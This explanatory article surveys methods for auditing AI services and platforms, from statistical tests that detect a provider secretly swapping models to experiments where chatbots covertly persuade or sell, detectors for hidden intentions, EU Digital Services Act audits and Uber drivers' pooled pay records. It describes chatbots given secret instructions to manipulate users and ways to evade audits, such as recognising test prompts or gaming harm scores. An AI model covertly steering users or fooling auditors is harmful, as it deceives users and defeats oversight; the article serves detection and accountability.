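Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 20 positions on average, as do two answers from the service. If both run the same model, a mixed pair, with one answer from each, should also match at about 20 positions, so the distance should be about 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 17 positions on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If 95% of the shuffled distances are below 1, a distance of 6 is a clear signal that the models differ.

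With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of the models, such as quantized ones. It was much less able to detect the mildest loss of precision tested. It nearly always detected a swap for a completely different model, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs of closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that nine companies were selling in the summer of 2024, based on four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the versions that Meta had published. Each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone would produce fewer than one among the 31 on average. In one test, Perplexity's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different company's model would have.

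Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, and all of the Together AI services they tested passed. The paper discloses his role in the company and says no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

A positive result shows that the outputs differ, but not why. Quantization, a hidden system prompt, a watermark or a badly implemented setting could each cause the difference. A positive result also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services' outputs was only moderately correlated with the gap in their accuracy.

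### Newer tests

A dishonest company might swap models for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this and other ways to avoid detection, including behaving differently on known benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company could recognise specially written test questions and send them to the genuine model.

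Honest companies also complicate testing, because they choose different temperatures and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these choices from a partial swap. It uses the original model to score how surprising each answer is, adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch are centred on what the model would normally produce, and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. The adjustment can correct for a different temperature because that shifts the scores of the whole batch, but it cannot account for some of a substitute model's answers.

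When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. In the settings where the researchers compared methods, model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power to detect the main substitutes once the tests were calibrated to allow for honest variation. But in one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% swap to the previous version of the same model, even with 400 answers.

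These comparisons need a trusted reference. Users can't download one for closed models such as Claude and GPT, but they can compare a service with its own past. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services this way every hour for over four months, mostly by tracking the probabilities of a single token. This costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for hourly model equality testing. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Without the providers' records, the researchers could not confirm what had happened.

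Only 23% of the services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the answers. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always picks its likeliest first token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied, and even a tiny change to the model can shift how often it picks each one. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. Later, they check whether the mix of answers has changed. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

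Comparing a chatbot with its past behavior can't reveal anything that was there from the start, and it can miss changes if it tests a different product from the one people use. These tests query the *API*, the interface through which other programs use a model, and Anthropic says the Claude Code problems of 2026 didn't affect its API. An outside monitor could have tested the API every hour that spring and found nothing, even though users' complaints were justified.

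When several companies sell the same closed model, users can compare the services as a partial substitute for a reference. During the 2025 routing fault, less than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud service went to the wrong servers, compared with 16% at the peak on Anthropic's own. Customers with access to both could have sent the same prompts to each at the same time. They would still have needed many answers to detect a fault that affected a minority of requests, and they could not have detected a fault common to both services this way.

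### What a group of users could do

Users don't need probabilities or a downloaded model to check whether a chatbot is getting worse at the things they care about. They do need to start before they suspect a change, and to keep the test the same:

1. Write a fixed set of prompts, most of them with answers that people can mark right or wrong.
2. Run them every week in the app that members actually use, each time in a new chat with memory off and the same settings. Spread them across many accounts, since a fault may stay with the same users.
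3. Save every answer with its date, the app's version and the model's name.
4. Remove those details, mix the new answers with old ones and have people score them without knowing which are which. They should score the old answers again too, because their standards may have risen.

If the chatbot normally gets 80% right, the group needs about 1,100 answers from before a change and 1,100 from after to reliably detect a fall to 75%. Fifty volunteers could collect these by running 22 prompts each before the change and 22 after. Detecting a three-point fall takes about 2,900 answers from each period. One person running ten prompts a day would need more than nine months to collect that many before the change, and as long again after it.

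With weekly tests at the 5% cut-off, a chatbot that never changes has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. The group could require a second failure on a fresh batch of answers before announcing anything, which lowers the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 12%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more formal approach, which updates a running statistic after each observation and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit chosen to control false alarms.

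The group's prompts determine which changes it can find. Algebra questions will not trigger a router that responds to distress, and they may not reveal an instruction to promote a view or product. The group should include some prompts on every subject where a hidden change would worry it, and compare the scores for each subject separately.

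## Chatbots told to persuade or sell in secret

A company can make a chatbot promote a product or an opinion by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, without changing the model. Users see only the answers. The commercial motive is growing. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to the desktop version of its AI-written search summaries in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

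The companies announced those ads. Researchers have studied covert promotion by giving chatbots secret instructions and randomly assigning people to use those chatbots. They know who was steered and towards what, so they can also measure how many people notice.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

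- The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

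An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to detect even in an experiment. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each. That is about 120 people per group for the open conversation and about 13,600 for the hidden arguments. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 1,050 people. A simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085, so the plausible range for the effect of the hidden arguments would run from −0.05 to 0.12.

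The design improves on this because the researchers knew people's initial views, and adjusting for them removes much of the noise from lasting differences between people. If first and last answers correlate at r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². That would be about 4,900 per group with a correlation of 0.8 and about 2,600 with 0.9, both still well above 1,050. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect was small, but much weaker evidence that it was more than zero.

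A small average effect can mean that the arguments were weak or that few people encountered them. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. If that happened with one participant in ten, and the hidden arguments persuaded those participants as well as an open conversation would, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly what the researchers found. Velez and colleagues emphasize that few people encountered the arguments, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation.

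That reasoning offers less comfort about shopping, where people come to the chatbot to ask what they should buy.

### Who notices a slanted adviser

A 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues had already found that a writing assistant set up to favour one viewpoint changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards (recounted in Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, *Unknown Unknowns*, 2026).

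Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss made-up financial or emotional problems with an AI adviser. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Each person got a neutral adviser, one with a hidden goal of pushing a harmful option, or one with both that kind of goal and a set of psychological tactics.

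In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the plain manipulative adviser, 59.6% with the one that had tactics and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the plain manipulative adviser and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. The tactics made little difference to how often people switched, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to get this effect.

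Even users of the neutral adviser often ended up with a harmful financial option. That outcome was about twice as likely with the manipulative adviser, so a user who has bought something useless after asking a chatbot has only weak evidence of manipulation.

Some participants mentioned a hidden motive in their feedback, although the researchers did not ask whether they had noticed one. In the financial problems, 13.2% of people with the plain manipulative adviser mentioned one, compared with 28.9% of people with the adviser that used tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. With about 39 people in each group, the financial gap is about six people and could be chance. Others may have noticed without saying so, but 76% to 87% of people in the manipulated groups called the adviser helpful.

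In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a Kindle title to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. Software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so without steering, about 20% of people should have chosen a sponsored book.

| Where people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
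|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column counts anyone who reported no bias as zero, which is why most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it hid its purpose. However, hiding its purpose also roughly halved the chatbot's effect, from 41 points above the 20% baseline to 21 points above it.

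A vague feeling of bias was poor evidence of covert persuasion. Of the people who used the chatbot that persuaded covertly, 14.6% reported bias. Judging from the published figures, so did roughly one in ten of those who used the search page or the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, where promotion had little effect on choices. Specific suspicions were more reliable. Among people who reported bias, 68% of the books named by users of the covert chatbot were sponsored, compared with 24% of those named by search users, which is close to what guessing would produce.

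*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 that subtly favoured one of two products. Awareness was higher in this earlier experiment, with about 61% of people noticing the steering. It is presumably easier to see which product the assistant keeps praising when there are only two. But about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and the steering had a significant effect even on those who noticed it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which tested chatbots that pushed views on defence spending, likewise found that recognising bias did not by itself make people less susceptible.

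Liking a chatbot is no sign that it is honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. A later correction undid the change in belief.

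### One slanted reply and a pattern across replies

The people in these experiments had to judge from one session. They could catch a reply that made a false claim or pressed too hard, but a slanted recommendation may do neither. In the book experiment, about half of those who chose a sponsored book after talking to the hidden persuader would have chosen one anyway, and no one could tell from a conversation whether that person was one of them.

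The wording of replies is also an uncertain guide to their effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A user who counts tactics such as guilt trips and false deadlines may therefore miss a chatbot that influences them without using many.

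Steering leaves a pattern over many purchases that no single reply shows. If shoppers knew which books were sponsored and that people choose them 20% of the time without steering, about 33 choices would usually be enough to detect the hidden persuader, which raised that rate to 40.7%. Detecting the weaker effect of listing sponsored books first would take about 290 choices. Real shoppers don't know which products are sponsored, and they have no baseline because a popular book may come up often on its merits.

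Users can get a rough baseline by asking the same model through another service, without the shop's instructions. Suppose the model recommends a brand of running shoe in 20% of fresh chats on the other service and 40% on the shop's site. About 80 answers from each would usually reveal the difference. Unlike the tests for changed models, this comparison also shows which product the difference favours. It doesn't prove covert steering, though, because the shop may simply have more of that shoe in stock.

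Users may be able to avoid some steering without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The request is worth trying because it takes only one sentence, but a company that learned of it could tell its chatbot to put the sponsor in the top row.

### Labels and warnings

Disclosure labels offer users limited protection because people overlook them or carry on regardless. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in a chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Researchers asked people in two of the groups about the "sponsored" icon, and about half said they had not seen it. In the book experiment, the labels and warning reduced the share choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically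 significant.

The effect of a notice seems to depend on what it discloses. On 2 August 2026 the European Union began requiring chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. A few days earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and conceal its goal. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

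In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, a warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. Researchers told some people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. But the estimate was imprecise, and its 95% interval includes a reduction of about 6 points in the AI's effect, roughly half of the effect without a warning. The two studies may therefore not conflict. The British participants also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which is more alarming than a general warning.

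This kind of notice depends on the company telling the truth about its instructions to the chatbot, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Searching replies for hidden intentions

If users cannot spot manipulative replies, perhaps software can. Srivastav and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of what they call hidden intention:

- vague answers that avoid responsibility
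- unjustified claims of authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe computer code
- covert advertising
- political slant
- flattery and agreement tailored to the user
- emotional pressure
- false or biased information

The text of a reply cannot show whether the company intended it. As the researchers acknowledge, a chatbot may flatter people or write unsafe code because of how its training turned out, without anyone at the company wanting it to. Only some flattering replies or unsafe code would therefore count as steering by the company.

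The researchers first checked that the ten kinds occur in real chatbots. They wrote five prompts for each kind and gave them to three models, and every model produced at least one example. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how common it is. The same prompt could produce a manipulative reply on one run and not on another.

Testing the detectors required replies already known to contain a hidden intention or not. Two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, were set up to show one only when a certain topic or context came up. Each of the ten kinds of hidden intention had 200 prompts in one setting and 200 in another, or 4,000 in all, and half of the prompts contained the trigger. People checked a sample of the labels. The manipulation was overt and fitted into a single reply, which should make it easier to catch than anything a careful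 company would do.

Simple classifiers, which convert a reply into a list of numbers and learn which numbers go with manipulation, failed when the setting changed. Their F1 score, which combines the share of manipulative replies caught with the share of flags that were correct, fell below 0.15 for several kinds of manipulation. A detector that catches 10% of manipulative replies and is right in 30% of its flags would score 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that merely sounded manipulative.

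AI judges, language models that assess other models' replies, can take context into account. The researchers tested them both with and without telling them which kind of manipulation to look for. Methods that looked strong in controlled conditions broke down in conditions closer to real use, and neither bigger models nor reasoning models solved the problem. Newer models may well be better judges, but they face a difficulty unrelated to their capability.

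### Too few manipulative replies to find

The researchers designed half of their test prompts to produce manipulation. In a real chatbot, manipulation might appear in only one reply in 1,000. At that rate, if a detector catches 95% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, then in 100,000 replies it would flag 95 of the 100 manipulative ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be manipulative, so an auditor would have to read about 54 of them to find one.

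| Share of replies that are manipulative | Share of flagged replies that are manipulative |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would raise the last figure to about 49%, but a stricter detector usually misses more manipulation. A second detector could recheck the flagged replies. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 27% of the replies that both flagged would be manipulative. In practice, two AI judges are likely to make the same mistakes, such as flagging an honest but pushy sentence.

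An auditor could look only at the share of all replies that are flagged. The detector would flag 5% of an honest chatbot's replies and 5.09% of this one's. To reliably detect that difference, the auditor would need about 460,000 replies and the detector's exact false-alarm rate.

Knowing where to look helps far more. If a chatbot slants half of its answers about one brand of mattress, the top row of the table applies to an auditor who collects only answers about mattresses. This works when the auditor has a definite suspicion, perhaps from a rumour about a sponsor. It does not help with steering that nobody has thought of, and some steering depends on the user rather than the topic. Srivastav and colleagues cite a study in which a model answered most people properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable, so an auditor whose messages showed no sign of vulnerability would never see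 the steering.

### How much a small shift matters

All this effort may be out of proportion to the harm if covert persuasion barely works. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI out-persuades experts in studies but that there is no evidence of this in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the studies suggest. The eight-week experiment supports them. An effect of one point is also close to that of ordinary campaign advertising, which moved vote choice by 0.7 points in research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

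The absence of real-world cases is weaker evidence than the experiment. If a company covertly steered opinion by a point, outsiders would find it very hard to detect, so we would expect few proven cases whether or not it was happening.

Small shifts can still decide very close races. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, half of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the side its owner favours. If the chatbot persuades 1% of these 2.5 million opponents to switch sides, the margin moves by 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point. This assumes that people who change their answer in a survey also change their vote.

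Covert steering is more concerning in shopping because the measured effects are much larger and the seller profits from every sale, not just from those that tip a result. A shop could also steer customers much less than it is able to, so as to stay hidden, and still profit. If its chatbot handles 100 million orders a year and switches one order in a hundred to a product that earns the shop $2 more, the shop makes an extra $2 million a year. A customer who orders 20 times a year would be steered about once every five years.

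## Uber drivers' records and EU access rules: which data would settle the question

Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. For an Uber driver, that includes years of trips and payments, whereas shoppers who suspect a chatbot of steering them usually have only its replies to go on. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled such records from 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. This was enough to compare pay before and after Uber changed how it set fares.

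### What the drivers' records showed

Uber used to price trips by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole UK. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, so Uber's share varies from trip to trip. Drivers cannot see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

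The files Uber had to hand over included the fares. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requested the data on the drivers' behalf and typically received 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no trip number to connect a fare with a payment, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
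| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract drivers' costs. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

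Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said that the share it keeps, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years, which agrees with the study's mean. But a company can truthfully report a stable average while taking more from most trips. If Uber keeps 29% of two £20 fares and 17% of another, its mean share is 25% and its median is 29%. The BBC wrote that Uber's commission had risen to 29%, without mentioning that this was a median.

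Uber added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. Worker Info Exchange's estimate that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year is also weak evidence, because it is based on Uber's worldwide commission, not the drivers' records.

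### What pooling added, and what was still missing

A single trip can show that Uber no longer takes a fixed 25%. One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32, when a 25% commission would have left £48. But a driver whose hourly pay has dropped can't tell from their own records whether other drivers' pay has dropped too, or whether they chose bad hours or demand fell in their area.

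The pooled records are much better evidence on that question. Of the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If each driver's pay had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others', a split this uneven would almost never occur.

The drivers' pay was not independent of one another's, though, because they shared streets, passengers and an economy. Some of them complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes like this. The drivers were also volunteers, and those who had lost money had more reason to sign up, because the study used data that Uber supplied from October 2023 onwards, after the pricing change.

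Uber also decides what the files contain. In February 2022 it stopped recording the passenger's fare in the field that had held it, and it resumed only when dynamic pricing arrived. Uber had been changing its payment system after a court ruling on drivers' rights, so it may not have been trying to hide anything. But the gap left the researchers without Uber's actual share of fares for the whole year before dynamic pricing.

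The records are even less useful for checking whether Uber offers different drivers different pay for the same work. Its chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". To test directly for personalised pay, researchers would need to see what two drivers were offered for the same trip at the same moment. The UK has about 100,000 Uber drivers, so if Uber offered a trip to a second driver at random, that driver would be among the 258 only about one time in 390. Even then, the researchers would struggle to match the two offers without trip numbers.

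The researchers' models, which predicted a trip's pay from more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, provide some indirect evidence about whether Uber adjusted pay for each driver. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, so drivers' past experience had become a poor guide to what a trip should pay. But a model trained on 2023 data explained about 89% of the variation in 2024, slightly more than the 84% that a 2021 model explained in 2022. The new system was therefore about as predictable as the old one once someone had enough data from it. Any adjustments for individual drivers were probably small compared with the differences between trips, unless some of the 60 details also identified types of driver.

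A similar American project, *FairFare* (2025), pooled 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips, though fees made up part of the gap. Uber says on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe, so rides pooled from several cities may mix different pricing systems.

### What EU law lets outsiders see

A request for personal data covers only the person who makes it, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some access to the platform as a whole. Its strictest rules apply to services with about 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, which is 10% of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, according to the law professor Steve Peers (2026, in *Digital Services Act*). Companies on the list must assess the risks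 their services pose to society, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

They must also offer a feed that does not depend on profiling, which users can compare with the normal feed. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, say that platforms should not nudge people towards the profiled feed and should stop profiling them while the non-profiled feed is on. The guidelines also say that showing someone particular content may count as an automated "decision" about them if it can have serious consequences. Privacy law gives people extra rights over such decisions, so this could eventually strengthen users' requests for their own data.

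Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access. Since 2023, platforms have had to provide public data, such as posts and view counts, to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing this access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X granted no applications in the first five months and accepted 4.7% in May 2024. Three employees handled the applications part-time. The Commission also decided that X may not forbid qualified researchers to collect public data with their own software.

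Platforms still differ widely in how they handle applications. Researchers' own reports suggest that X rejects about three quarters of them and TikTok approves about three quarters, according to Snurblog, media researcher Axel Bruns's blog.

Public data would not have settled most of the disputes about feeds, because it does not show who saw a post or why. Internal data might, and researchers have been able to apply for it since late October 2025, when the rules that put this part of Article 40 into practice took effect. Those rules, published on EUR-Lex, set up a portal through which researchers, platforms and national regulators deal with each other. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains the steps:

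1. A researcher applies through the portal and says which data they need.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether the researcher meets the conditions. For most large platforms this is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.
3. If so, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.

### How access works in practice

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). No application had been approved by mid-September, according to notes on a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

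*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened and learned in February 2026 that they had failed five of seven conditions. They work full-time at universities but failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding country. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

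Applicants also have to guess what to ask for. Bruns's notes describe the platforms' catalogues of available data as underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and argues that companies use this to offer only aggregated, ready-made datasets. Country averages would be little help in finding steering aimed at a small group. Researchers have asked for data from A/B tests, but until a regulator approves a request, nobody knows how much of an assignment log a platform would have to release.

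These rules also do not cover much of the steering that users suspect. Most online games and shops are not on the Commission's list. Researchers may use internal data only to study systemic risks, and a small bias in matchmaking would be hard to present as one.

### What the yearly audits check

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors assessed, among other things, whether the platforms explained their recommendations and let users change them. The law does not define the "most significant" criteria that platforms have to explain, so each platform and its auditor set their own standard. The review found inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

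The auditors followed a standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed staff, watched procedures and sometimes repeated them. This works for a company's accounts, where controls usually keep working, but a feed can change overnight. A button that turns off personalization can also exist and match its documentation, yet have very little effect.

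A platform's explanations can also be wrong. The review cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have missed these errors.

*Beyond the Checkbox* recommends adding test accounts, which auditors can use to check what a control does. They could, for instance, give accounts very different viewing histories and then turn personalization off. If the off button works, those accounts' feeds should differ no more than the feeds of identical accounts.

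*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested TikTok in this way. The DSA bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The researchers ran three pairs of accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos. Each pair had one "minor" and one "adult" with the same interests. The researchers found no sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements, which advertisers pay it to show, to minors' interests. But other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, matched minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal advertisements matched adults'. The match was strongest for promotions that the creator had not labelled.

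TikTok was therefore apparently obeying the ban, which covers only advertisements that the platform itself is paid to promote. A feed that recommends make-up videos to a teenager who likes make-up will include paid ones even if the software cannot identify them, so the result does not show that TikTok pushes hidden advertising at children. Six accounts are also a small sample, however many videos they watch. Still, the study found a gap in children's protection that an auditor checking only for compliance with the ban would have missed.

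Auditors sometimes object. In this year's reports, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age. A company can also report the same problem every year without fixing it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports.

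### Scoring well without reducing harm

A platform that knows how an auditor will measure it can improve its score without improving its service. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse one way to do this. Suppose an auditor uses software that scores posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and averages the scores of everything a platform recommends. The software gives one post 0.9 and another 0.1, although both contain the same hateful message in different words. If 20% of recommendations are hateful and the rest score zero, the platform's average is 0.18 with the first wording and 0.02 with the second, even though users see the same amount of hate.

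The proposed remedy is to group posts that mean the same thing and give every post in a group the group's highest score. Both wordings then count as 0.9, and switching between them gains nothing. The auditor can also calculate a guaranteed limit on harm:

share of harmful recommendations ≤ platform's average score / α

Here α is the lowest group score among the harmful groups. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.85, so a platform with an average of 0.20 can have at most 23.5% harmful recommendations. With the original scores, the lowest score for any harmful post is 0.10, so the same calculation gives a limit of 200%, which rules out nothing.

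The guarantee holds only if the groups are right, although one version in the paper allows for labelling errors. The guarantee does not cover new wordings the platform invents after the auditor publishes the groups, or sampling error in a real audit. The tests used artificial data, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a real feed.

Platforms could also evade an audit by recognising test accounts and treating them well, or by suspending the steering during the week of an inspection. Auditors can make this harder by choosing their dates at random and by comparing what test accounts see with records donated by real users. If the donated records consistently show worse treatment, the platform may be treating the test accounts differently, though real users' habits could also explain the gap.

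### A ladder of access

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One's own history | Have my results changed, or departed from a known baseline? | Whether other people's did too |
| Many users' histories | Is the change general, and whom does it affect? | What caused it |
| Simultaneous comparisons | Does the platform treat people differently at the same moment? | Usually, why it does |
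| Assignment logs | What did a randomized test do to people? | The effect of rules that apply to everyone |
| Rerunning the system with changed inputs | Which facts about a user change the outcome? | How people react to the outcome |
| Code, with proof that it is the code in use | What rules does the system follow? | What a trained model does in practice |

The drivers reached the second rung and would reach the third by making simultaneous comparisons. Two drivers parked side by side could compare their offers, though Uber rarely has a reason to offer both the same trip. On social media, researchers can create matched test accounts, which also let them identify which trait causes a difference.

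An assignment log would have settled the question that the pooled records could not. Suppose Uber had introduced dynamic pricing for a randomly chosen half of its drivers and later released the list. If average hourly pay varied between drivers with a standard deviation of £4, about 26 drivers from each half would usually have been enough to detect a difference of £3.14, the fall in the study. Without a log, 258 drivers could not show the cause. (Drivers compete for the same passengers, so the new system might also have affected the half who were not on it. Assigning whole cities would reduce this problem but would require many cities.)

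A company could falsify a log. Drivers could check the trips and payments in it against their own files, but they could not check which group they had been in. Uber could guard against suspicion that it had altered the group assignments by publishing a hash of them before the test began, as operators of verifiable draws do with their secret numbers.

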